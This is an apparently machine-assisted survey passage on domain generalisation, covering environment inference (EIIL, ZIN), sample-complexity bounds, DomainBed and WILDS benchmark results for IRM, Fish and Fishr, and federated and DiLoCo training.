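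On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on colour and predicts with 85% confidence. Each correct prediction contributes a gradient of −0.26 and each wrong one contributes 1.47, and these cancel over the pooled data. Putting the correct predictions in one environment and the errors in the other stops them cancelling. Colour then matches the label in 100% of images in the first environment and 0% in the second, while shape matches it in 75% in both. This split exposes the shortcut more clearly than the original environments do.

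EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy on the test images with reversed colours, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.3% with ERM, 78.7% with GroupDRO using inferred environments and 84.6% with GroupDRO using the true groups. In a test on detecting toxic online comments, the figures were 61.6%, 67.0% and 69.8%, in the same order. However, the comment experiment still used some group labels, because Creager and colleagues tuned every method on worst-group accuracy in the validation data.

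EIIL works only if the reference model relies on the shortcut. If the label noise in Colored MNIST were 5% instead of 25%, shape would match the label in 95% of the images and colour in 85%, so an ERM reference model would rely mainly on shape. Splitting the images by this model's errors would produce one environment where shape matches the label in every image and another where it matches in none, while colour would match in 85% of both. The final model would then discard shape and keep colour.

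Creager and colleagues observed this reversal. With less than 10% label noise, ERM did well and EIIL failed. A reference model built to use only colour worked at every noise level, but building one requires knowing the shortcut in advance. On Waterbirds, partly trained reference models worked better than fully trained ones, perhaps because networks first learn easy features such as background colour.

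### Why pooled data are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no method can identify the invariant features from pooled inputs and labels without some further assumption. Their example has two possible origins for the same dataset. The percentages show how often each feature matches the label:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, if shape is invariant | 75% | 75% | 75% |
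| Colour, if shape is invariant | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Shape, if colour is invariant | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour, if colour is invariant | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both cases, shape and colour are independent among images with the same label and source. Each combination of shape, colour and label is therefore as common in the pooled data of one case as in the other. An algorithm given only the pooled data must return the same model for both cases, and a model that relies on one feature is wrong in at least one of them.

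Lin and colleagues built a dataset called MCOLOR for the second case. EIIL's test accuracy was 67.2% on Colored MNIST but 17.8% on MCOLOR, where its reference model relied on the invariant feature. IRM, which had the true environments, reached 66.4% on Colored MNIST and 84.7% on MCOLOR.

### Learning a division from side information

The remedy in ZIN is to use additional information $Z$ about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A small network $\rho$ turns $Z$ into weights that divide the example among $K$ environments. A second model learns features $\Phi$ and a shared classifier $w$, and each environment also has its own classifier $w_k$. The objective is

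$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\ldots,w_K}\; R(w,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\Phi) - R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big]$$

where $R$ is the pooled risk and $R_k$ weights each example by its share in environment $k$. The bracket measures how much better a separate classifier does than the shared one. The network $\rho$ looks for a division that makes this difference large, while $\Phi$ learns features for which no such division exists.

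The side information must meet two conditions, which restate the criteria for a useful division:

- Once the invariant features are known, no division based on $Z$ helps to predict the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ changes its relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues proved that ZIN then selects exactly the invariant features, and that it fails if either condition does not hold. The proof covers selecting features from a list and extends to linear combinations, but it does not cover deep networks in general. It also assumes that every feature adds some information and that adding a second feature cannot hide a violation caused by the first.

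EIIL violates the first condition because it assigns each example to an environment individually. This amounts to using the example's index as $Z$, which makes the division flexible enough to separate examples by label. More generally, $Z$ must not be a direct cause or effect of the label.

In a test on satellite data, models classified land cover in Africa after training on other continents. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy, while ZIN reached 62.5% with climate as side information and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two ZIN results to climate itself helping to predict land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% without side information, so its assumption can hold in practice.

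More side information can also help. In a test on recognising smiles, where gender was the shortcut, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one other attribute of the face, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

### The total-variation version

Total variation measures how much a function changes over its domain. In image restoration, penalising it removes noise, and using absolute gradients preserves sharp edges better than using squared gradients. Lai and Wang showed in 2024 that, under some conditions, the penalties of IRM and ZIN are total variations of the risk with squared gradients. They proposed replacing the average squared gradient with the square of the average absolute gradient. For two equally weighted environments with gradients of 0 and 4, this changes the penalty from 8 to 4.

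Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) also make the penalty weight $\lambda$ trainable in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*. They note that the earlier version can fail because its environments are too similar or its penalty is too rigid. A separate set of parameters $\Psi$ adjusts $\lambda$ to increase the penalty, while the main model is trained to reduce the total loss. In the version based on ZIN, $\rho$ also helps to increase the penalty. They report better results than with a fixed weight in most of their experiments.

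However, a trainable weight cannot make up for an uninformative division. When the images are divided by file number, the gradient of the colour-only model is zero in both halves, so increasing $\lambda$ has no effect. Where the penalty is positive, maximising over $\Psi$ pushes $\lambda$ towards the largest value allowed, so the user must choose limits and a training time instead of $\lambda$. The convergence proof uses steps that shrink so fast that their total length is finite, so the parameters must converge, but not necessarily to a solution.

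### How many environments?

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat environments as random draws from a larger population, as a study might sample hospitals from a country. They ask how many environments a model must be trained on to have an error of at most $\tau$ in almost every new one. They assume that some model in the chosen class has an error of at most $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment, for some margin $\alpha$. The environments need not be related in any other way.

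The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension. The class shatters a set of environments if, for every way of sorting them into "pass" and "fail", it contains a model with an error below $\tau - \alpha$ in all the "pass" environments and above $\tau$ in all the "fail" ones. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

For example, suppose the class contains only a shape-based and a colour-based classifier. Two classifiers can produce at most two patterns of passes and fails, but shattering two environments requires four, so the dimension is at most 1. It is exactly 1 if one classifier passes and the other fails in some environment.

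With $n$ training environments, the learner chooses the model with the lowest worst-case error among them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new environments where its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

A nearly matching lower bound holds if a few constructed environments are added to the population. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning a class with $d = 5$ takes about 100 environments to keep failures to at most 5% of new ones. The dimension $d$ is never much larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of a class's flexibility, defined as the largest number of examples the class can label in every possible way. If the environments are similar, $d$ can be much smaller.

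The learner also needs enough examples from each environment to estimate every model's error there. Worst-case training is then sufficient without an invariance penalty. Pooled ERM can fail because it might select a model with 0% error in half the environments and 50% in the other half over one with 30% error in all of them.

This guarantee does not cover the test on Colored MNIST, where worst-case training relies on colour, because the test environment with reversed colours does not come from the same population as the training environments. The bound is also vacuous with only two environments. Dwork and colleagues address a new hospital much like those in the sample, whereas invariance-based methods aim to handle more extreme changes.

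### How different must they be?

The number of environments matters less than how much the shortcuts vary between them, according to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. They measure this variation by $\gamma$, which is based on the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the invariant features. In a linear model with normally distributed data, $d$ dimensions and $k$ invariant ones, reliable recovery requires a number of examples per environment of the order of

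$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed in each, so the total stays the same. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the total to a quarter. If the shortcuts do not vary at all, no amount of data is enough.

The formula assumes that the shortcuts vary in every direction across the environments. This requires more environments than spurious dimensions, as in the condition Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM. A few very different environments are therefore enough only if there are few shortcuts.

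Computation can be a separate obstacle. Assuming that a related search problem is hard, Zhou and colleagues constructed cases where the data identify the invariant direction, but only an impractically slow search can find it. This can happen with just two environments and one invariant direction.

One simple check of a proposed division into environments is to compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest. On Colored MNIST, the difference is 0.2 for colour and 0 for shape, but 0 for both when the images are divided by file number. The check can mislead when the distribution of the inputs shifts. If $Y = X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and the variance of $X_1$ is 1 in one environment and 9 in another, the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.95 although the relation is invariant.

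In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that the method found from 20% to 100%. The evidence from photographs is weaker because the "high-diversity" versions also removed the bias that the environments shared. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84% between the two versions, so the shortcut had probably become less useful for predicting the label.

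### How many examples per environment?

Patel's bound on the number of examples needed to find the direct causes also depends on how much the relation between the non-invariant sets of inputs and the label differs across environments. Halving this difference at least quadruples the number needed. The smallest environment limits the method, which estimates the relation separately in each environment. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, four causes and five environments, the method found exactly the right causes in none of the eight runs with a sample size of 250, and in three of the eight with 2,000.

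In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) proposes that the number of examples needed per environment equals a constant divided by the number of environments, plus a fixed minimum. The rule requires that the loss is bounded, the hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension and the labels are not too ambiguous. In one illustration, the minimum is 50, and each environment needs 142 examples when there are 10 environments and 59 when there are 100.

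The proof does not support this rule. It assumes that one shared classifier has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment. This is false unless one classifier is best in every environment. If two hospitals give the same images opposite labels, separate classifiers can label every image correctly, while any shared classifier is wrong half the time, regardless of sample size. If one classifier is best everywhere, the training gap that the rule is meant to control is never positive, so the rule imposes no requirement.

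Zheng (2026) considers very small samples in a companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, and argues that strongly penalising complex models can keep the loss in new environments close to the training loss. The analysis covers bounded losses and kernel models, a class of flexible functions with a well-defined measure of complexity. The bound has one term that shrinks as the penalty and the sample grow, and another that depends on the distance between the training and test distributions.

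The first term is too small because the proof rescales an average as if it were a sum. Correcting this makes the term 100 times as large for 10 environments with 100 examples each. More training data does not reduce the second term, which exceeds the largest possible loss once the average distance passes about 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.83. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good model, since a strong enough penalty produces one that ignores its inputs and does about equally badly everywhere.

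### Hospitals, websites and languages

Real sources often differ in how they label data as well as in their shortcuts, which violates the assumption that the features that should predict the label relate to it in the same way in every source. Suppose a lesion matches the recorded diagnosis in 95% of images from a careful hospital and 75% from a careless one, while a scanner artefact matches it in 80% of images from both. An invariance penalty would then favour the artefact. IRM tolerates unequal noise in a numerical target, but wrong yes-or-no labels change the average label, as do different diagnostic thresholds.

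Unequal disease rates cause a similar problem even if every label is correct. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. Pneumonia rates were 6.8% and 1.3% in two of the X-ray collections studied by Compton and colleagues. At those rates, a patient with the sign would have a 37% chance of pneumonia in the first collection and a 10% chance in the second. Giving both classes equal weight in each hospital removes this difference, but does not remove differences caused by inconsistent diagnoses. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) also shows that learning invariant features is error-prone when class frequencies change, and combines it with a correction for the change.

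A hospital's name may therefore be a poor basis for dividing data into environments. If one team applies the same diagnostic standard throughout, dividing its images by scanner or year could vary the artefacts while keeping the labels comparable. But if doctors use portable scanners mainly for the sickest patients, the choice of scanner depends on the illness, which violates ZIN's first condition.

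Websites pose the same difficulty when their moderators define "toxic" differently. For a language model, the label is the next word, and the appropriate next word in the same sentence may differ between two sites. Treating each site as an environment would then penalise the model for using real knowledge about context as well as for using shortcuts.

When the environments are languages, the main problem is a lack of overlap. An English and a Japanese sentence may share no words, so their labels can be compared only through features that have similar values for a sentence and its translation. If the features also reveal the language, the overlap disappears. Researchers can create overlap by translating the same examples, provided that the translation preserves the label. *Invariant Gradient Alignment* did something similar by rewriting each problem for several subject areas.

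Four hospitals are too few for a useful guarantee of the kind that Dwork and colleagues give. A web crawl may contain thousands of sites, but many have too few pages for a reliable estimate. Merging small sites gives larger samples but loses variation, the trade-off that Peters and colleagues described.

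## Results on distribution-shift benchmarks

Many of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods and chose the datasets, networks and tuning themselves. Benchmarks remove these choices by running every method on the same data under the same rules. On the two best-known benchmarks, DomainBed and WILDS, ERM has been very hard to beat.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because published comparisons used different networks and different tuning, and some papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings. The first release contained nine algorithms and seven image collections:

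| Dataset | Environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the colour shortcut | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | 4 styles, from photographs to sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| Office-Home | 4 styles | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 |
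| DomainNet | 6 styles | 586,575 | 345 |

Each environment takes a turn as the test environment while the networks train on the others. For every algorithm and test environment, the researchers drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. For the five collections without digits, they started from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training pictures.

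With this recipe, ERM reached 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, beating the previous best results of 84.5% and 65.5%. Mansilla and colleagues' networks had scored about 20 points lower on PACS, with or without a gradient mask. The network and training recipe therefore made roughly ten times as much difference as the mask.

### Three ways to choose the settings

Twenty trials produce 20 models, and someone has to pick one. Normally, the choice falls on the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples that resemble the test data. In domain generalisation there are no such examples, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

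- **Training-environment selection** holds out a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on these examples.
- **Leave-one-out selection** trains without one of the training environments, measures accuracy on it, and repeats this for each of them. The settings with the best average win, and a new model trains with them on all the training environments.
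- **Test-environment selection** uses held-out examples from the test environment, with a single look at each finished model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for reference but do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of these selection rules, but whether IRM finished ahead of ERM depended on the rule. IRM averaged 66.0% to ERM's 67.0% with training-environment selection, and 69.2% to ERM's 68.9% with test-environment selection.

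IRM's lead over ERM with test-environment selection came entirely from Colored MNIST, where access to test data raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2% and ERM's from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about one point below ERM with training-environment selection and almost two points below it with test-environment selection. In the later DomainBed results that Ramé and colleagues report, IRM fell behind ERM with test-environment selection, averaging 66.9% to ERM's 68.7%, mainly because IRM did much worse on DomainNet and Office-Home than before.

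### Why nearly every method scores 52% on Colored MNIST

With training-environment selection, all nine algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST. This looks like guessing on a two-class problem, but it is an average of two good results and one terrible one. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in the third. The table gives the accuracy of ERM from the later results:

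| Colour matches the label in the test environment | Colour matches the label in the pooled training data | ERM's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 71.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 72.9% |
| 10% | 85% | 10.0% |

In the first two rows, the training data includes the reversed environment, which cancels out the colour shortcut. Shape, which matches the label 75% of the time, is then the best feature, and ERM learns it on its own.

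In the last row, colour is the better predictor in both training environments. Suppose one of IRM's 20 trials has a well-chosen penalty and learns to use shape. Its accuracy on held-out training data is at most about 75%, while a trial with a weak penalty relies on colour and gets about 85%. The rule picks the colour-based model, which gets 10% on the test images. Even a model that read digits perfectly in the first two cases would only bring the average to about 53%.

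Leave-one-out selection did even worse, with 34.2% for ERM and 36.3% for IRM. With only two training environments, leaving one out means training on a single environment, where nothing distinguishes a shortcut from an invariant feature. When the reversed environment is one of the two, a network that has learned colour from one fails badly on the other. Selection can then favour settings under which a network learns very little, which probably explains the low scores.

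Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Choosing settings is also a learning problem, and it needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Ramé and colleagues object that choosing settings by performance on the training environments favours shortcuts whenever they predict better than the invariant features. It also cannot distinguish models that perform equally well there but differently elsewhere. They argue that, in practice, a user would label a few examples from the new environment before relying on a model.

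That is a reasonable description of careful practice, but a user who has such labels is no longer doing domain generalisation. The user could also use the labels to help choose between models trained in quite different ways, as Kostin and colleagues do, or add them to the training data. A fair test would therefore compare invariance-based methods with alternatives that also use the labels.

### The record of IRM, gradient matching and masks

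In the first published DomainBed results for Fish, Shi and colleagues reported an average of 67.1% with training-environment selection, compared with 67.0% for ERM, 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for CORAL, which matches feature covariances across environments. Fish was 1.5 points better than ERM on DomainNet and 2.1 points worse on Terra Incognita. A 0.1-point difference in the average is too small to be meaningful, since the standard errors on single datasets were as large as 1.3 points.

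Ramé and colleagues later published a longer comparison, including both gradient masks. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST and averages the other six datasets:

| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on test environment | Test-environment selection, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 68.7% | 70.5% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
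| AND-mask | 65.5% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| SAND-mask | 64.6% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Fish | 67.1% | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| Fishr | 67.1% | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 69.2% | 71.0% |

Fishr's 70.8% was the best average of the 18 methods compared, but it relied on test data for model selection. With training-environment selection, reported only in the paper's appendix, Fishr was half a point ahead of ERM and slightly behind CORAL. About three quarters of its larger lead over ERM under test-data selection came from Colored MNIST, where Fishr scored 68.8% and ERM 57.8%. Ramé and colleagues stress that Fishr was the only method to do at least slightly better than ERM on all five collections of real images. This consistency is the best evidence for Fishr, although its margin on PACS was 0.2 points, no larger than the standard error.

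Both masks did worse than ERM in every column. The AND-mask lost 3.2 points on Terra Incognita and 3.4 on DomainNet with test-environment selection, and gained only 0.8 on Colored MNIST. The AND-mask's success on the spirals did not carry over to any of these image datasets.

IGA penalises differences between the environments' mean gradients. On Office-Home, applying this penalty to the whole network reduced accuracy from ERM's 66.4% to 56.9%, while applying it only to the last layer gave 67.2%. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the early layers need freedom to adapt to the different pixel patterns of photographs and drawings. If so, penalising gradient differences throughout a network can reduce accuracy when the environments look very different.

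### WILDS

Most DomainBed datasets test generalisation across artificial shifts, such as from photographs to drawings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves remark that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, such as new hospitals, countries and customers.

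Each dataset has its own measure of success, often one that stresses the worst cases. Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six of them, using the benchmark's own networks, settings and selection rule:

| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRM | CORAL | GroupDRO | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap: correlation with true wealth, 23 countries | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Camelyon17: accuracy at detecting tumours, 5 hospitals | 70.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
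| FMoW: accuracy on satellite images in the worst region | 32.8 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| CivilComments: accuracy at detecting toxic comments in the worst group | 56.0 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 69.1 | 72.8 |
| iWildCam: macro F1, 324 camera traps | 31.0 | 15.1 | 32.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| Amazon: accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, 7,676 reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 53.3 |

Fish has the best score on the first four datasets. Its largest gain is on CivilComments, where the environments are demographic groups mentioned in the comments. CivilComments is the only one of the six datasets whose test groups also appear in training, so a model must do well on every known group rather than on a new one.

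Much of that gain does not require gradient matching. A baseline that only reweights the training data reached 66.2%, which accounts for 10 of the 17 points between ERM and Fish. IRM did practically no better, at 66.3%. Fish's further 6.6 points over reweighting are still a respectable result, especially as Shi and colleagues report achieving them without the special sampling that the non-ERM baselines used on this dataset.

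On iWildCam, by contrast, Fish scored a macro F1 of 22.0, below ERM at 31.0 and CORAL at 32.8. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species, then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Shi and colleagues write that Fish performs at a similar level to the best method on this dataset, but in their own table it is almost 11 points behind. Fish also scored below their own rerun of ERM, which reached 25.1.

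Results for the same method ranged from 25.1 to 31.0, so smaller differences between methods may not show that one is better. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across runs was 6.4 points, which is larger than the gap between ERM and Fish.

### Do causal features transfer better?

IRM and related methods aim to find features whose relation to the label is stable, and their usual justification is that causes have this property. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this justification directly in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* by choosing the causes by hand instead of using an algorithm to find them.

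Nastl and Hardt used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several environments. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the outcome, then compared models trained on these features with models trained on all features.

Nastl and Hardt found that the models with all the features were more accurate than the causal models in every task, both in the familiar environments and in the new ones. Extra features can improve accuracy in a new environment even if they are less stable. But the causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new environment, so the causal features were not noticeably more stable.

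Causal methods for domain generalisation performed no better than standard models trained on hand-picked causal features. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or selected variables that performed no better than the hand-picked ones.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that Nastl and Hardt never checked whether their causal features were stable. Several of these features had a relation to the outcome that changed between environments, while some non-causal features kept a stable relation and improved the predictions. On this reading, the assumptions behind causal generalisation did not hold in these datasets, so the experiment does not show that causal features fail when those assumptions hold.

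The reply is a convincing explanation. Kostin and colleagues' regression has the same structure, in that adding a stable effect of the target halves the error. But the explanation gives practitioners little help. In 16 realistic tasks, knowing the causes was not a good guide to what would transfer, and methods designed to find stable relations from the data did no better.

### When the right answer depends on the source

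Newer work has moved away from seeking one predictor that suits every environment. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) ask when a model benefits from information about its environment, and they distinguish two situations.

In one case, a single function of the input gives the best prediction in every environment. For example, a picture of a dog shows a dog whether it is a photograph or a sketch. Information about the environment then cannot improve the best achievable accuracy, and a flexible enough model trained by pooled ERM can reach that accuracy with enough data. Zhu and colleagues think this describes the common image benchmarks and explains why ERM does so well on them.

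In the other situation, which Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift, the best prediction for the same input differs between environments, as when two readers disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. They assume that the best prediction given the environment is always at least $\gamma$ more probable than the next most probable one, and that the best predictions for two randomly drawn environments differ on at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Under these assumptions, they prove that ignoring the environment raises the error rate by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the increase is at least 9 percentage points.

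This bound applies to invariant predictors as well, since they also look only at the input. No invariance penalty can recover the loss.

Zhu and colleagues tested a model on product reviews from the Amazon dataset in WILDS, where the star rating that goes with a text depends partly on the reviewer's habits. When they also gave the model 20 other reviews by the same person, without the ratings, average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. In the published WILDS results, which use a different language model, 10th-percentile accuracy was 52.4% for IRM and 54.2% for ERM.

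The other language test used sentences rated for sentiment by several annotators, who often disagreed. ERM reached 49.1% accuracy and IRM 48.1%. Adding details such as the annotator's age and home region raised ERM's accuracy to 90.5%. This jump is suspiciously large, because people of the same age and region also disagree with each other. The much smaller gain on Amazon is probably a better guide.

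Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, apply a similar idea to images. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each source on shared features, and also learns "style" features that identify the source. Given a batch of unlabelled images from a new environment, LADDER gives the most weight to the classifiers from the sources with the most similar style. Using test inputs in this way makes the problem easier than domain generalisation as defined here.

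On FMoW, LADDER reached 50.2% accuracy, while ERM and IRM both reached 46.7%. Giving all the source classifiers equal weight already produced 49.7%, so most of the gain came from training and combining separate classifiers rather than from matching styles. In the worst region, LADDER's lead over ERM was 0.8 points, less than the variation between ERM's runs.

The weighting mattered more for camera traps. LADDER's accuracy on iWildCam was 61.7%, compared with 44.4% for equal weights, 42.3% for ERM and 34.6% for IRM. But its macro F1 was only 11.6, compared with 11.2 for ERM and 6.2 for IRM, so its accuracy gain over ERM must have come mostly from common species. These scores are not comparable with those in the WILDS table because Jiang and colleagues trained on only 64 locations and used a different training loss.

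### A 2026 benchmark with video, sound and text

Other research develops methods for models that combine several kinds of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight of these methods under a common protocol, as DomainBed did. They used six datasets covering action recognition, motor fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis. Every method had the same data splits and used training-environment selection, and the study trained 7,402 networks in total.

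The table shows average accuracy when the models trained on several environments. For action recognition, it gives the results with video and sound. The last column is for a model trained on data from the test environment:

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
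| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That fits the sentiment task but understates the eight-point gain on motor faults. Their other criticism, that no method is reliably best, is better supported. The best method on kitchen actions, for instance, came last on motor faults, below ERM.

The comparison did not include IRM, Fish, Fishr or the gradient masks. The most similar method tested was JAT, which, like DANN, trains features so that a second classifier cannot tell the environments apart. JAT's average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than ERM's for every task and every combination of inputs tested. DANN, by contrast, scored lower than ERM on DomainBed.

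The last column overstates the room for improvement, because a model trained on the test environment can also learn patterns that hold only there, which no method could learn from other environments.

### What strong pretrained models change

Zhu and colleagues also measured ERM on PACS with networks newer than DomainBed's ResNet-50, training only a linear classifier on top of each. Average accuracy was 98.6% with a large version of CLIP. It was 96.1% with a large version of DINOv2 and 95.4% with a large version of DINOv3, both of which were pretrained on images without labels.

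The 18 methods in Ramé and colleagues' comparison all scored between 82.6% and 86.3% on PACS with training-environment selection. Replacing the network with CLIP gained about 13 points, while replacing the algorithm changed the result by less than four. Extra information also helped larger networks less. Giving the classifier the style of each picture added 1.4 points with a small DINOv2, 0.2 with a large one, and nothing with the large CLIP.

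One reason may be that these networks already represent different styles similarly. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at PACS pictures in the feature space of a pretrained network. Pictures of the same class were scattered but formed a connected group across the training and test styles. They were no longer connected after ordinary fine-tuning by ERM, and the researchers propose keeping the new features close to the pretrained ones.

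CLIP also scores well on PACS because the captioned web pictures it learned from surely included sketches and cartoons, so the "unseen" style is new only to the linear classifier. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how CLIP would handle a shift that its pretraining data did not cover. CLIP's poor results on American camera-trap pictures, described in the first section, show that such shifts exist.

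Zhu and colleagues did not run IRM, Fish or Fishr on these networks. The error rate on PACS was already 1.4%, so those methods could have lowered it only slightly.

### Why ERM is hard to beat

Pretraining explains part of ERM's strength, but not why several methods did worse than ERM from the same starting network. The selection rule does not explain this either, at least for real images. Even when models were selected using test data, IRM, V-REx and both masks trailed ERM once Colored MNIST was excluded.

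The number of environments is a more plausible explanation. DomainBed models are trained on two to five environments at a time, and Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that even in a linear model, IRM can need more environments than there are spurious features. But IRM's worst result in the WILDS table was on iWildCam, which has hundreds of environments. Having that many creates a different problem, because each environment has little data. The iWildCam training set has about 580 pictures per camera, spread over some 180 species, which is very little for estimating a separate gradient or risk for each camera.

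The best-supported explanation is that most of these benchmarks do not contain the problem the methods were designed to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label is correct. Ramé and colleagues similarly distinguish environments that differ in appearance from those in which a shortcut changes strength. When only appearance differs, there are few unstable relations for a penalty to remove.

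The results also support the usual defence of invariance-based methods, that they help when their assumptions hold. On Colored MNIST, with models selected on the test environment, IRM, V-REx and Fishr were 9 to 11 points ahead of ERM. IRM also did best in every comparison on reversed data in the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, who had built the shortcuts themselves.

Terra Incognita comes from the camera traps that supplied the field's standard example, and its backgrounds are a real shortcut. IRM nevertheless scored 2.5 points below ERM there with test-environment selection. Only Fishr and Mixup, which trains on blends of pictures from different environments, did better than ERM. IRM may do poorly here because each camera has its own background, which identifies the environment. Guo and colleagues showed that IRM can fail in this situation.

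Users can rarely check beforehand whether the assumptions hold. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call them untestable, because each method assumes a different kind of invariance, which can be checked only in the new environment. A user who knows enough about a shortcut to be confident in the assumptions may not need the penalty, because they can often remove the shortcut from the data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe randomly altering the training images as a way to do this. On the original Colored MNIST, converting the images to greyscale worked better than IRMv1. Invariance-based methods are therefore most useful for unidentified shortcuts that vary between sources, a case that neither DomainBed nor WILDS tests separately.

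## How distributed training changes gradient agreement

When hospital records or phone data cannot be shared, each machine holds data from one source, so the data is already divided into environments. Training across these machines closely resembles gradient matching, since each machine computes its own update and a central step combines them. Whether the combined update favours agreement between the sources depends on the order of the steps.

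### Three ways to share the work

In data-parallel training, the standard method inside a data centre, every worker holds a copy of the same model. One step works as follows:

1. Each worker computes the gradient on its own batch of data.
2. The workers exchange their gradients and average them.
3. Every worker takes the same step along the average.

The result is the same as on one machine with a very large batch. The workers have to communicate at every step, which requires fast connections.

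Local SGD communicates less often:

1. A server sends the current parameters $\theta$ to every worker.
2. Each worker takes $K$ gradient steps on its own data without contacting the others.
3. The server averages the workers' parameters, and the result becomes the new $\theta$.

With $K = 1$, this is data-parallel training. When the workers are clients with private data, the method is called federated averaging (FedAvg), and often only some clients take part in each round.

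Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted local SGD to language models trained in distant data centres. Each of $k$ workers takes about 500 steps with an inner optimiser, AdamW, which is a common variant of Adam. The total change that a worker makes is its pseudo-gradient, $\theta - \theta_i$. The server averages these into $\Delta$ and passes the average to an outer optimiser, Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running sum $v$ of past rounds. In the usual implementation, with the settings from the paper, the update is

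$$v \leftarrow 0.9v + \Delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.7(\Delta + 0.9v)$$

Replacing the outer optimiser with plain averaging turns DiLoCo back into FedAvg with a different inner optimiser.

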